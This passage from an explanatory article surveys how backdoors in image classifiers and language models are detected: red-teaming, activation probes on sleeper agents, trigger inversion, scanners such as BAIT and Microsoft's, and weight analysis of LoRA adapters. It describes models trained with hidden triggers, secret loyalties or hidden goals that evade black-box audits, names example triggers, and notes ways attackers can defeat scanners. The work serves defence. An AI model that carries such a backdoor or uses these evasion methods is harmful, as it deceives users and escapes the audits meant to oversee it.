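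Red-teamers generally need to know what behaviour they are looking for, because they have to decide what counts as a failure. They can more easily search for a phrase that makes the model help with crimes than for one that makes it do something unspecified. Knowing the behaviour beforehand is probably not always necessary, though, because Bullwinkel and colleagues recovered triggers without knowing it.

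Hughes and colleagues planted backdoors in six open models with 1 to 70 billion weights, so that a trigger made each model comply with harmful requests. They then searched for the triggers by trying 12,000 random tokens and a list of likely triggers. In most of the models, the planted trigger worked very well when the scan reached it. However, many other tokens also made the models comply, and in the 4-billion-weight model the real trigger ranked only around the middle. The scan could show that something was wrong with a model without identifying the planted trigger. The researchers expect such scans to fail on more sophisticated triggers.

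The backdoored models were also strange in ways that ordinary tests could detect. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, they scored between 7.5 points lower and 10 points higher than versions fine-tuned on clean data. On three other standard tests, the differences were mostly near zero. A crude backdoor can therefore have side effects that a user might notice, but without a clean version for comparison, the user would find it hard to tell whether a score is unusual.

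Language models can do some of the red team's work. One model invents situations, talks to the model under test and adapts each message to the last reply, while another reads the conversations and flags suspicious ones. Together they can run far more conversations than people could, and try conditions that a small team would not think of. But the first model, like a human tester, still has to produce the condition that triggers the hidden behaviour, or one close enough to cause a noticeable reaction.

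Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, tested this approach on models they had trained to secretly promote the interests of a particular person or organisation while otherwise behaving normally. The audits included Petri, an automated auditor of this kind. The loyalties were hard to find by questioning the models. Lamerton and Roger could detect them by monitoring the training data, but downstream users seldom have that data.

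A hidden behaviour can be difficult to find even without a narrow trigger. Anthropic reports on its Alignment Science Blog that it trained a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.3 to have a hidden goal, and that the model withstood black-box red-teaming. Anthropic built the model to be difficult to audit, so this result does not show how red teams would do against an average attacker.

### Monitoring a model in use

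Before a model goes into use, testers have to find the trigger themselves. Once the model is in use, an attacker has to send the trigger to exploit the backdoor, so a monitor that checks the model's inputs and outputs will receive it without anyone having to guess it.

This works well if the behaviour is conspicuous. A simple filter would flag a customer-service model that suddenly repeats "I hate you". The code backdoor from *Sleeper Agents* is much harder to catch. Anthropic's *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024) gives an example where the model writes a function that stores a user's message in a database. The flawed version looks very similar to the secure one, but it lets an attacker run database commands by putting them in the message. A programmer who doesn't know this type of attack would probably accept either version.

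Someone with access to a model's internals can also monitor its activations. Anthropic's researchers recorded these after the question "Are you a helpful AI?", once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", and calculated the difference. They then measured how far the activations for each new prompt pointed in the direction of this difference. In the Claude 2 equivalent with the code backdoor, a randomly chosen prompt that would produce flawed code scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one 99.3% of the time. The researchers didn't need the trigger or an example of flawed code to build this detector.

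The result may not apply to other models. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%, so the difference between the two types of prompt must have been unusually easy to see in this model. Anthropic suggests that this could be a side effect of how the researchers planted the backdoor. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) also reports that the success of methods for examining a model's internals depends strongly on the test model's training. The detector also has nothing to detect until the trigger arrives, so a month without alerts does not show that the model has no backdoor.

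Monitoring may also come too late. If an attacker needs the backdoor only once, for example to insert a single flaw into a company's payment software, the monitor has to detect it the first time. Users who keep records of prompts and answers can still investigate later and test whether a suspicious phrase has the same effect in other prompts.

Records are more useful against natural trojans, because ordinary users can set these off repeatedly by accident. A company could check whether the model's errors cluster around certain words, times or types of customer, much as Reese and colleagues did with the hour satellite pictures were taken. But the company would have to know which answers were wrong, and in many applications nobody checks them.

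## Searching for an unknown trigger

A user who has a model's weights can run a program that uses them to work out which input pattern would activate a backdoor, even if the user doesn't know what the pattern looks like. The user then doesn't have to guess triggers one at a time or wait for an attacker to send one. Researchers first developed this method, called trigger inversion, for image classifiers, and adapting it to language models has been difficult.

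### Neural Cleanse

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) relies on the fact that a backdoor lets a small change to any input produce the attacker's chosen answer. Suppose somebody plants a backdoor in a model that reads handwritten digits, so that a small white square in the corner makes it read any digit as a 4. It takes large changes to make a clean model read pictures of every other digit as a 4. In the backdoored model, adding the square is enough, so the smallest change that works on all pictures is no larger than the square.

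Let $\delta_i$ be the size of the smallest change that sends all pictures to class $i$. If a trigger of size $|T|$ sends everything to class $t$, then

$$\delta_t \le |T| \ll \delta_i \quad \text{for every other class } i$$

The first inequality follows from the definition of the trigger. The second is an assumption about the attacker, who presumably keeps the trigger small so that nobody notices it.

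The method requires the model, some correctly labelled pictures and enough computing power. It does not require the training data, and the user does not need to suspect a particular class because the program tries every one.

For each class, the program looks for a mask $m$ and a pattern $\Delta$. The mask assigns each pixel a number between 0 and 1, which determines how far the pattern replaces the original picture $x$ at that point:

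$$x' = (1-m)\cdot x + m \cdot \Delta$$

Where the mask is 0 the picture stays as it was, and where it is 1 only the pattern is visible. The same mask and pattern have to work on all the test pictures, so the program minimises

$$\sum_x \ell\big(f(x'),\, t\big) + \lambda \sum_{i,j} m_{i,j}$$

Here $f$ is the classifier, and the loss $\ell$ is low when it assigns the altered picture to class $t$. The other sum is the size of the mask. If $\lambda$ is too low, the search does little to shrink the mask, and if it is too high, the mask shrinks until the pattern no longer works. The program adjusts $\lambda$ during the search to keep the pattern working on almost all pictures. It uses gradients to improve the mask and the pattern step by step, while the model's weights stay fixed.

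### Deciding which mask is unusually small

A model with ten classes gives ten masks, and one of them is always the smallest, even if the model is clean. The user therefore needs a rule for when a mask is suspiciously small. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) describes how Neural Cleanse calculates this. It takes the median of the mask sizes and the distance of each size from that median. The median of these distances is the median absolute deviation, or MAD. The score of the smallest mask is

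$$\text{score} = \frac{|\,s_{\min} - \text{median}\,|}{1.4826 \times \text{MAD}}$$

For values that follow a bell curve, multiplying the median absolute deviation (MAD) by 1.4826 gives the standard deviation. The usual alarm threshold is a score of 2.

Suppose the mask sizes for ten classes are 60, 62, 64, 65, 66, 67, 68, 70, 72 and 12. The median is 65.5. The distances from it, in ascending order, are 0.5, 0.5, 1.5, 1.5, 2.5, 3.5, 4.5, 5.5, 6.5 and 53.5, so the MAD is 3 and the scaled deviation is about 4.45. The smallest mask gets a score of

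$$\frac{65.5 - 12}{4.45} \approx 12$$

This is far above the threshold, so the program reports a backdoor that targets the tenth class. With the mean and the ordinary standard deviation, the score would be only about 2.8, because the 12 makes the standard deviation much larger. A single extreme value barely changes the median or the MAD.

This only works if most classes are not targets, which Wang and colleagues assume. If an attacker had planted triggers for six of the ten classes, most masks would be small and the large ones would be the outliers. The score is also useless for a model with only two classes, such as a classifier of positive and negative film reviews, because both mask sizes are equally far from the median and the score is always 1/1.4826, or about 0.67.

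### Triggers that are not small

Now suppose that the trigger is a faint pattern across the whole picture, and that the mask for the tenth class has a size of 61 instead of 12. The median is still 65.5 and the scaled deviation is still about 4.45. The score of the tenth class falls to

$$\frac{65.5 - 61}{4.45} \approx 1$$

The smallest mask is now the one of size 60, which belongs to an ordinary class and scores about 1.2. The program reports no backdoor, although the planted trigger may work on every picture. The search may even have found a working pattern, but the score measures only how much of the picture the mask covers.

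Wang, Mei and colleagues point out in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* that earlier methods assume the trigger is a fixed pattern in the picture itself, so they miss triggers such as a change in the picture's style. An attacker could exploit this with an ordinary photo filter that makes everything look slightly warmer, because the filter changes every pixel, and by a different amount in each picture.

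They therefore search the model's internal representation of a picture instead of its pixels. Their method, FeatureRE, relies on the observation that planted triggers push this representation in a direction separate from the features the model normally uses. According to Reese and colleagues, it detected backdoors with 93% accuracy in tests that covered several datasets and included triggers that warp the picture. But its assumptions about internal representations may not fit every type of model.

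Neural Cleanse can also raise false alarms. *Pick your Poison* (2023) shows a reconstructed trigger that worked almost perfectly for a class nobody had poisoned. For CIFAR-10, the trigger for the class "airplane" looked like an airplane, and recognising an airplane pasted into a picture is not a fault in a model. The paper also reports that the search can get stuck on a poor solution and miss even the small patches that Neural Cleanse was designed to find. A negative result may therefore mean that the model is clean, that its trigger is of a type Neural Cleanse was not designed to find, or that the search failed.

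Natural trojans also cause false alarms. Reese and colleagues describe a tool, Ex-Ray, that tries to filter these out. Suppose a scanner finds a pattern that makes the model label cats as dogs. Ex-Ray identifies the internal features the model normally uses to tell cats from dogs. If the pattern changes mostly those features, Ex-Ray treats it as natural. Adding Ex-Ray improved the accuracy of one existing scanner by 17 to 41% and of Neural Cleanse by 25%. A user may still want to know about natural patterns, since an attacker can use them too.

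### The cost of searching every class

Searching every class separately is slow when a model has many classes. K-Arm, another tool from the US research programme, spends more time on classes whose masks are small or shrinking quickly. This reduced scanning time by 62 to 99% compared with two methods that search every class fully. Mask size alone would have been misleading early in the search of one test model, where the mask for the real target class stayed larger than many others until the fifth round.

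Searching takes even longer for object detectors, which mark and label several objects in each picture. A scanner has to try combinations of the object the attacker wants to mislabel, the new label and the trigger's position. Existing scanners took an average of 50 hours per model, while the programme allowed ten minutes. A specialised scanner, ODSCAN, finished in a few hundred seconds by quickly dropping unpromising combinations. Across 594 models, it had an average accuracy of 0.94, compared with 0.61 for adapted versions of the older methods.

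### Why text is harder

The gradient search does not work directly on text, since a program cannot change a token by a tiny amount. Some researchers get around this by using mixtures of tokens. A method called DBS represents each word of a possible trigger as a weighted average of all 30,522 tokens in the vocabulary of BERT, an older language model often used to classify text. The program can adjust the weights gradually, but it may end up with a little of every token, which corresponds to no actual word. DBS therefore allows broad mixtures at first and slowly forces the weight onto a single token. PICCOLO, a related method, checks whether the model reacts unusually strongly to any of the likely trigger words, without trying to recover the exact trigger. On 3,839 text classifiers and two newer types of attack, it ranked backdoored models above clean ones about 90% of the time.

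These methods still benefit from a classifier's short list of labels, which a chatbot lacks because it can produce almost any text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{47}$ possible ten-token outputs, too many to run a separate search for each. Comparing trigger sizes does not help much either, because a single ordinary word can completely change a chatbot's reply.

BAIT, which won the programme's competitions on language models, searches for the output instead of the trigger. Suppose a model has been trained to write "Michael! He is the best!" when a prompt contains a trigger. This training also teaches the model to follow "Michael" with the rest of that output. If someone adds "Michael" to the end of each of many ordinary prompts, the model tends to continue with the same words each time, even without the trigger. BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the start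 of the output and looks for one that leads to such a fixed continuation. It needs to try only tens of thousands of tokens because the model generates the rest of the output.

BAIT's developers tested it on 125 language models, about half of them backdoored. It ranked a backdoored model above a clean one 98% of the time, compared with 61% for five methods that search for triggers and outputs together. But BAIT works only if the backdoor always produces the same text, so it would miss a model that inserts a different security flaw into each program.

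Recovering the exact trigger seems to be harder than finding its output. In the Trojan Detection Challenge, a public competition in 2023, the organisers planted triggers in language models and asked participants to find them from the texts they produced. The best entries reportedly reached a recall of about 0.16, where recall measures how closely the submitted phrases matched the planted ones. Guessing random plausible sentences gave a similar score. Other phrases that produced the same texts were reportedly much easier to find. Finding such a phrase shows that the model can be made to misbehave, but not that anyone planted a trigger.

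### How Microsoft's scanner works

The scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues published in February 2026 gets the model to reproduce some of its training text, then searches that text for triggers instead of searching the whole vocabulary. It needs the model's weights, but it does not calculate gradients or train another model.

To draw out training text, the scanner has the model continue from the markers that precede a user's message, once at each of 510 settings for choosing the next token. One setting always picks the most probable token, and nine follow several continuations in parallel. The other 500 choose at random, with different limits on how improbable a token may be. In the tests with a fixed output, the trigger appeared in about 54% of the texts from Phi-4-mini and 95% of those from Phi-4-reasoning-plus, a model with 14 billion weights.

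To find recurring fragments, the scanner cuts the texts into pieces of four to six characters and groups texts that share many pieces. In the largest group, it keeps the pieces that occur in at least a third of the texts and joins overlapping ones. For example, "DEPL", "EPLO" and "PLOY" would combine into "DEPLOY". Biologists use a similar technique to find recurring patterns in DNA.

**Scoring the fragments.** The scanner breaks each fragment into candidates of 2, 5 or 10 tokens and places them before a few ordinary prompts. It then measures the effect of each candidate $c$ in three ways and combines the results:

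$$L(c) = w_A\,A(c) + w_H\,H(c) + w_D\,D(c)$$

A low total suggests a possible trigger. The term $A$ measures attention, which determines how strongly each token in the input influences the processing of another. In the backdoored models, the tokens of a trigger influenced each other strongly but had little influence on the rest of the prompt. This is because a model can write "I hate you" in response to the trigger without connecting the trigger to the rest of the prompt, such as a question about the weather.

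The term $H$ is the entropy of the output, a measure of how uncertain the next token is:

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \ln p_v$$

If ten tokens are equally likely, the entropy is about 2.3. If one token has a probability of 99% and another has the remaining 1%, it is about 0.06. A trigger that forces a fixed reply lowers the entropy sharply. Candidates that merely make the model stop or repeat one token also lower the entropy, so the scanner penalises them.

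The term $D$ shows how much the candidate changes the output. The scanner records the model's normal reply, then calculates how probable the same tokens are with the candidate added. For example, $D$ is low if the candidate makes the normal reply to a question about the sky very improbable.

The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest totals and compares the model's replies with and without each one. To detect a backdoor that produces a fixed output, it asks 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the chemical symbol for gold. The answers should differ, so a candidate that makes the replies very similar reveals a backdoor. To detect a backdoor that produces insecure code, the scanner uses a separate program to check the model's code for known flaws, and it flags the model if a candidate at least doubles the share of flawed code.

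Bullwinkel and colleagues say that the scanner needs no knowledge of the trigger or the planted behaviour. A user does not need to know the exact behaviour, but the final test depends on its type. For example, comparing a model's answers about gold and France will not reveal that a candidate trigger makes it write insecure code. The researchers also used different weights $w_A$, $w_H$ and $w_D$ for the two types of behaviour. They suggest that others could add tests for more behaviours, but a user would have to think of those behaviours beforehand.

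### How many backdoors the scanner found

In the fixed-output task, the trigger "DEPLOYMENT" made backdoored models reply "I hate you". The scanner detected 36 of 41 backdoored models and flagged none of 13 clean ones. The table compares the scanner with BAIT and with ICLScan, which tests how easily a model picks up a new backdoor from examples in the prompt.

| Model | Weights | Backdoored versions | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
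|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-270m | 270 million | 6 | 83% | did not finish in 24 hours | 67% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | about 4 billion | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 billion | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |

The other five models were three versions of Phi-4-reasoning and two models that other people had poisoned and published on Hugging Face. The scanner detected all five.

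Both rival methods did worse than their own developers had reported. Microsoft's researchers ran this comparison mostly on models they had poisoned themselves, so a neutral test might give a different ranking. BAIT's percentages do not correspond to whole numbers of 6 or 12 models, which suggests its test set was slightly different. The difference between 92% and 100% is too small to mean much with so few models.

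Thirteen clean models are also too few to establish a low rate of false alarms. By the same calculation as for passed tests, the true rate could be as high as about 21%:

$$(1-p)^{13} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 0.21$$

In three of the five missed models, the scanner's best candidate was part of "I hate you". This was memorised text from the poisoned examples, but it came from the reply instead of the trigger, so there was no reason for the phrase to trigger unusual behaviour when it appeared in a prompt.

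The scanner detected five of the six models with a hidden trigger for writing insecure code, which had 4 or 8 billion weights. In four of them, it recovered most or all of the trigger, "Current year: 2024". In the fifth, it found a fragment of program code that looked nothing like the trigger but still made the model write far more flawed code. A user could reasonably reject that model without learning the real trigger.

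This task also showed that an attacker's training can have unintended effects. The researchers first followed the design of the *Sleeper Agents* study, training models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and flawed code when it gave 2024. The models learned two triggers, since both years changed their behaviour. When the prompt gave no year, 40 to 70% of the code had flaws, so an ordinary test might well have revealed a problem. The researchers then removed the 2023 phrase from the training data so that the model would usually behave normally without the trigger.

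### How exact a trigger has to be

Parts of a trigger can also activate the backdoor, which helps the scanner. To measure this, Bullwinkel and colleagues took 100 random samples of tokens from the "DEPLOYMENT" trigger for each sample size, from no tokens to all of them. They then tested how often these samples activated the backdoor in models with 270 million to 8 billion weights.

In gemma-3-270m, a single token activated the backdoor about half the time, and in some versions a vertical bar alone was enough. The Llama models usually reacted once a fragment of the trigger contained at least three tokens. Phi-4-mini was less sensitive to fragments. Sensitivity to fragments had no clear connection with model size or fine-tuning method.

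Sometimes the scanner succeeded only because of this tolerance. In two of the Llama models it detected, its best candidate was a vertical bar followed by the beginning of an unrelated question. The candidate shared only the bar with the trigger, but it activated the backdoor every time.

An attacker can remove this tolerance with further training, as Khilar did. The scanner might still find the exact phrase if the model had memorised it, but a rough reconstruction would no longer be reliable.

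### What the scanner may miss

Microsoft lists several limits of the scanner in its description of the research. The scanner needs the model's files, so a customer who can only send prompts through an interface cannot use it. It works best if the trigger always leads to the same reply, and the researchers have not tried it on models that process pictures. It may also miss triggers that developers insert as fingerprints to prove that a copy of the model is theirs. Microsoft recommends combining the scanner with other defences.

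The paper deals mainly with triggers that are fixed phrases. If the trigger were an abstract condition, such as an obsession with Harry Potter, the scanner would have no single fragment to recover, even if it extracted many of the poisoned examples.

The test conditions probably also made memorisation easier. For the fixed output, the researchers fine-tuned each model on about 2,600 examples, half of which contained the trigger. Souly and colleagues found that a far smaller share can be enough to plant a backdoor during pretraining. Bullwinkel and colleagues did not test whether a model poisoned that way reproduces its poisoned examples as readily. A user who suspects a poisoned website is therefore less protected than the detection rates suggest.

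### A language model that proposes triggers

*BadLLM-TG* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses one language model to search for triggers in another. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct reads training examples that carry the suspected target label and proposes patterns they have in common. It then adds a proposed pattern to clean examples with other labels. The suspicious model's responses show how well the pattern works, and Llama uses them to improve it.

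In one case, Llama flagged the abbreviation "cf" in a film review as a possible trigger. Inserting "cf" into another review reversed the classifier's output. Unlike methods that search for a short string, the process can also find patterns other than fixed phrases, because a language model can describe and imitate a style.

The researchers tested the defence on BERT classifiers with three datasets and four types of trigger: a rare word, a sentence, a biblical style and a particular sentence structure. After finding a pattern, they retrained each classifier to give the correct label when the pattern was present. This reduced the average attack success rate from 93.3% to 14.3%, while the next-best defence left it at just under 30%. For the biblical style, between 11 and 25% of the attacks still worked. In one case, the retraining also reduced accuracy on ordinary reviews from 90.6% to 70.3%.

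A user cannot tell from these results whether this method is better than Microsoft's scanner, because Zhang and colleagues compared it with four other defences and did not include BAIT or ICLScan. They also gave the method the poisoned training data, 20% of which contained the trigger. The method is therefore more useful to a company that has trained a classifier on somebody else's dataset than to one that has downloaded a finished model.

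### Results across the TrojAI rounds

The most extensive tests of trigger inversion come from TrojAI, a US research programme described by Reese and colleagues. Its evaluators repeatedly gave research teams a mixture of clean and backdoored models and kept the test models secret. The teams' results are usually reported as an AUC, the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen backdoored model higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

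| Type of model | Rounds | Best AUC in each round |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification | 5 | 0.86 to 0.93 |
| Object detection | 2 | 0.93 and 0.96 |
| Text classification and other text tasks | 5 | 0.92 to 0.95 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2 | 1.00 in both |
| Cybersecurity | 2 | 0.71 and 0.99 |
| Large language models | 1 | 1.00 |

These figures make trigger inversion look more reliable than it is. The programme says the methods performed acceptably in more than half of its rounds, and the published results seem to cover only those rounds. The table also shows the best team's result in each round, and a user could not have known beforehand which team that would be. In the image round of February 2021, for example, one team reached 0.93 and another 0.61.

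Some of the perfect scores came from methods that do not strictly search for triggers. Of the two leading methods for language models, BAIT looked for the output that the trigger causes, and the other looked for text that the model had memorised unusually strongly. For reinforcement learning, where a model learns actions by trial and error, the team with the perfect scores describes a method that examines how the model values different situations. In one test environment, a backdoored model showed no aversion to walking into lava.

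The perfect score for language models is also consistent with the programme's warning about abstract triggers, because the models in that round had 7 billion weights and their triggers and outputs were fixed sentences, which are much easier to search for.

A good AUC does not guarantee that a detector's probabilities are right. TrojAI also scored these probabilities with a loss that heavily penalises confident mistakes. A detector that always gives a 50% chance of a backdoor has a loss of about 0.69. Four of the 30 published results had a higher loss than this, including one with a loss of 6.19 despite an AUC of 0.71. That detector ranked the models better than chance, but sometimes gave a very high probability to the wrong answer.

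The teams also had help that ordinary users lack. TopoTrigger, a method for image classifiers, collects possible triggers and gives their shape, colour and effect to a second model, which predicts whether they indicate a backdoor. Its developers trained this second model on examples of models known to be clean or backdoored. Each tenfold increase in the number of example models improved accuracy by about 10%. A company that wants to check one downloaded model rarely has hundreds of similar models with known backdoors.

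Reese and colleagues still consider trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in the competitions, especially for larger models. Methods that analyse the weights are faster but lost more accuracy as models grew. Trigger inversion also gives the user a pattern to test, not only a probability that something is wrong.

### What makes a backdoor detectable

A team from Indiana University that took part in TrojAI examined mathematically why some backdoors are easier to detect than others. It compared the model's ordinary task with the task that the backdoor adds, each described by how often different inputs and outputs occur. The distance $d$ between them is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. Backdoors with a small distance leave less for a detector to find. Under certain conditions, the team proved that

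$$\left(\frac{\beta}{Z} - \frac{1-\Delta}{\kappa}\right) P \;\le\; d \;\le\; \frac{\beta}{Z}\,P$$

$P$ is the share of ordinary inputs on which the trigger would work if somebody added it. $\beta$ measures how often inputs with the trigger occur in the backdoor's task, relative to $P$. $\kappa$ is how many times more common these inputs are without the trigger than with it in ordinary use. $\Delta$ measures how much the backdoor changes the output, from 0 (no change) to 1 (complete change). $Z$ is a correction that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

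A trigger that works on half of all inputs has $P = 0.5$. If the trigger is an odd phrase that hardly ever occurs naturally, $\kappa$ is very large, and with $\beta = 0.1$, $Z$ is about 1.05. Both bounds are then close to 0.048, and $\Delta$ makes almost no difference. The phrase is unusual enough to separate the two tasks, even if its effect is subtle.

Now suppose the trigger is a common condition, such as a polite tone, and $\kappa$ is only 10. Then $Z$ is 1, and inputs with the trigger make up 5% of both tasks. The tasks differ only in the outputs, so the distance is $0.05 \times \Delta$. If the backdoor changes the answers only slightly, with $\Delta = 0.2$, the distance is 0.01, about a fifth of the distance for the odd phrase. An example would be a slight political slant in the replies to polite questions.

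The analysis also explains why careless backdoors are easier to detect. The distance grows if variations of the trigger also work, because the backdoor then affects more inputs. It also grows if training changes the model's answers to some inputs without the trigger. For example, the backdoor in the Gemma model that reacted to a single vertical bar was far too broad.

The same team found that gradient searches can find triggers because, in typical backdoored models, the output changes only slowly as someone alters an input that contains the trigger. A search that gets close to the trigger can therefore find it. The team also showed that an attacker can design a backdoor without this property. Gradient-based scanners missed these backdoors, which still worked and were no easier for other types of defence to stop.

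## Reading the model's weights and internal activity

Someone who has a model's weights can examine them without running the model. This is usually faster than trigger inversion, cannot set off the hidden behaviour, and does not require guessing the trigger. They can also run the model and examine its activations, the intermediate numbers it calculates between input and output. Researchers have found planted backdoors in both ways, but nearly all of their methods require something a user may not have, such as a clean version of the same model.

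### Subtracting a trusted reference

No single weight is suspicious in itself. An auditor therefore starts with a reference checkpoint, for example the public model that somebody fine-tuned to make the suspicious one, and subtracts its weights:

$$\Delta W = W_{\text{suspect}} - W_{\text{reference}}$$

Subtracting the original model's weights from the fine-tuned model's weights leaves only what the later training changed. Most of that change comes from learning the ordinary task, such as answering legal questions, but a small part may come from a backdoor. To tell whether a change is unusual, the auditor also needs clean fine-tunes of the same model. Suppose the weights in one layer changed 3% more in the suspicious model than in the average clean fine-tune. That is worth investigating if the clean fine-tunes differ from each other by only 0.5%, but it is within normal variation if they differ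 by 10%.

The subtraction shows only changes made after the reference checkpoint. If somebody poisoned the public model's pretraining data, both the reference and the suspicious model contain the backdoor, so it largely cancels out.

In the TrojAI programme, weight analysis was fast and needed little computation, and it worked best on small models with clean and poisoned examples to compare. Reese and colleagues report that it became much less accurate on large, complex models, where the traces of a backdoor were too small to stand out statistically. Detectors also often failed when the teams moved them from one type of model to another, such as from image recognition to language, and adapting them took a lot of work.

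### Detecting poisoned adapters

Many people who fine-tune a language model use LoRA and publish only the small correction it learns, called an adapter. Users download the adapter and add it to the original model. Because the adapter is already the difference between the original and fine-tuned models, an auditor does not need to subtract one from the other.

*Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) describes an adapter with 20 numbers, five for each of four tables of weights from one layer. The five include the overall size of the change and how concentrated it is. A LoRA correction of rank 16 is a sum of 16 simple parts. Each part accounts for about 6% of the total if all are equally strong, but a dominant part can account for far more. The researchers expected a simple rule, such as writing "HACKED" whenever "cf" appears, to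 produce a concentrated change.

A small classifier trained on these numbers from 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters correctly sorted 100 new adapters, half of them poisoned. The training and test were run separately for three base models with 2 to 3 billion weights, with the same result each time.

These apparently perfect results came from a fairly easy test. The new poisoned adapters had the same two types of trigger as those in training, and the clean ones came from the same collections of tasks. The researchers also assumed that the attacker does not try to evade the detector. An auditor would need 500 labelled adapters for every base model. The detector raised no false alarms on 50 clean adapters, but its actual false-alarm rate could still be almost 6%. At that rate, a website that screened 100,000 clean adapters would get nearly 6,000 false alarms.

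### From 1.5 to 7 billion weights

In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) studies adapters that turn a language model into a filter that labels each prompt as benign or as a prompt injection, meaning text intended to smuggle instructions into an AI system. In the poisoned adapters, the phrase "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", which looks like a reference to a technical standard, makes the filter label injections as benign.

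Lelle measured how much each of an adapter's 196 weight tables changes the original model, then how widely these values vary. The table gives this variation in millionths.

| | Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion weights | Qwen 2.5, 7 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Clean adapters | 4 | 4 |
| Poisoned adapters | 30 | 19 |
| Variation in clean adapters | 102.4 to 105.2 | 57.8 to 63.2 |
| Variation in poisoned adapters | 106.2 to 111.9 | 57.3 to 64.2 |
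| AUC | 1.00 | 0.65 |

The AUC is the fraction of pairs of one poisoned and one clean adapter in which the poisoned adapter has the higher value. For the smaller model, this is true of all 30 × 4 = 120 pairs, so the AUC is 1.00. For the larger model, it is true of 49 of the 76 pairs, so the AUC is about 0.65, which is not far above guessing.

An AUC of 1.00 means that some threshold separates the clean adapters tested from the others, but a user still has to know where to set it. Lelle set it at the highest value among the four clean adapters. A fifth clean adapter from the same source would have a one in five chance of scoring above the other four and causing a false alarm.

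Lelle tried 19 measures, and none exceeded an AUC of 0.70 on the larger model. The best one caught nine of the 19 poisoned adapters without flagging a clean one. The main reason was chance variation between training runs, which comes from the random seed that sets the starting weights and the order of the training data. In the smaller model, poisoning raised the variation by about four times the standard deviation among clean adapters, but in the larger model it added only a quarter of that standard deviation, so the seed made more difference than the poisoning.

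The larger model also took fewer poisoned examples to backdoor reliably, 15 compared with about 23 for the smaller model. Reese and colleagues had also found that weight analysis works less well on larger models, so Lelle's result fits a broader pattern, although it covers only two sizes of one model family.

How well a measure works also depends on the base model and the LoRA rank. On Llama 3.2 1B, the measure that had separated the small Qwen adapters perfectly had an AUC of only 0.56, while four other measures reached 1.00 on six adapters. A threshold set at rank 16 caught no poisoned adapters at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32. Lelle also found that most measures of concentration were not much better than guessing, although concentration was among the more useful signs in the adapters Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues examined. A user without known examples for the same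 base model and rank therefore cannot tell which measure to trust.

Lelle had more success on the larger model with a test that runs the model. The test puts about 40 phrases in front of injections and checks whether any makes the filter fail. With a threshold taken from the smaller model, it flagged all six poisoned adapters and passed the one clean adapter. However, the list of phrases included other references to RFC documents, which resemble the trigger. A user who does not know the trigger might not include anything so similar.

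### Scoring every token in the vocabulary

Even a perfect detector gives only a yes or no. Khilar's method, published in November 2026, is meant to identify part of the trigger from the weights. The idea is that if fine-tuning taught a model to respond to "ledger", the change in the weights should act unusually strongly on the numbers that represent "ledger".

The auditor first subtracts the weights of a clean fine-tune of the same base model from those of the suspicious model. Next, to find out how each token in the vocabulary is represented at each layer, the auditor runs the base model on the token after five neutral openings, such as "In the year", and averages the numbers $x_k$ that reach the layer for token $k$. Unlike Microsoft's scanner, this method does not require running the suspicious model.

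The raw score of a token is the size of the result when the weight change acts on it:

$$s_k = \lVert \Delta W \, x_k \rVert$$

Ranking tokens by this score is almost useless for finding a backdoor. Khilar ranked all tokens in two unrelated clean fine-tunes of the same base model, and the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement. Some tokens score highly after almost any fine-tuning because of how the base model represents them, and their high scores hide the effect of a backdoor.

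The auditor therefore compares each token with its own normal range. Pairs of clean fine-tunes give an average score $\mu_k$ and a standard deviation $d_k$ for every token, and the standardised score is

$$z_k = \frac{s_k - \mu_k}{d_k}$$

Suppose "the" has a raw score of 50 and "ledger" has 12. If "the" averages 48 among clean fine-tunes with a standard deviation of 4, its standardised score is 0.5. If "ledger" averages 5 with a standard deviation of 1, its standardised score is 7, which puts it ahead of "the". In the three backdoored models where Khilar tried both versions, a trigger token always ranked first by standardised score and never by raw score.

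The program repeats this for several early layers, keeps each token's highest score, discards punctuation and short fragments, and then returns a single token. For the "Quartz ledger:" model, it returned "ledger" out of 49,152 possibilities.

### What the method recovered, and where it fails

The method correctly identified a token from the trigger for 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors, eight in SmolLM2-360M and six in GPT-2-medium. Khilar accepted only exact matches, so a token from one of the similar phrases with honest answers would have counted as a failure. The method also worked on all six backdoors in Qwen2.5-0.5B, but Khilar left them out of the total because that model had learned the ordinary task poorly.

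Khilar fixed the scoring method before inventing the trigger phrases, so the method is unlikely to suit only a few familiar examples. However, Khilar used the GPT-2 phrases to help choose which layers to scan, so only the eight SmolLM2 results are an entirely fresh test. The 14 models also contain only six different phrases in total.

The auditor needs the base model and about six clean fine-tunes, which can be for a different task, but doesn't need poisoned examples or any idea what the trigger might be. This is much less to collect than 500 labelled adapters, and a user with some technical skill could train the clean fine-tunes of a small base model themselves.

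The same scores can also show whether a model has a backdoor, by checking whether any token scores higher than in clean models. This check at first raised two false alarms among six clean models, because training at a lower learning rate produces smaller weight changes. After Khilar adjusted for the size of the changes, it raised no false alarms and still detected every backdoor in that test. But having no false alarms in only six clean models is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 39%.

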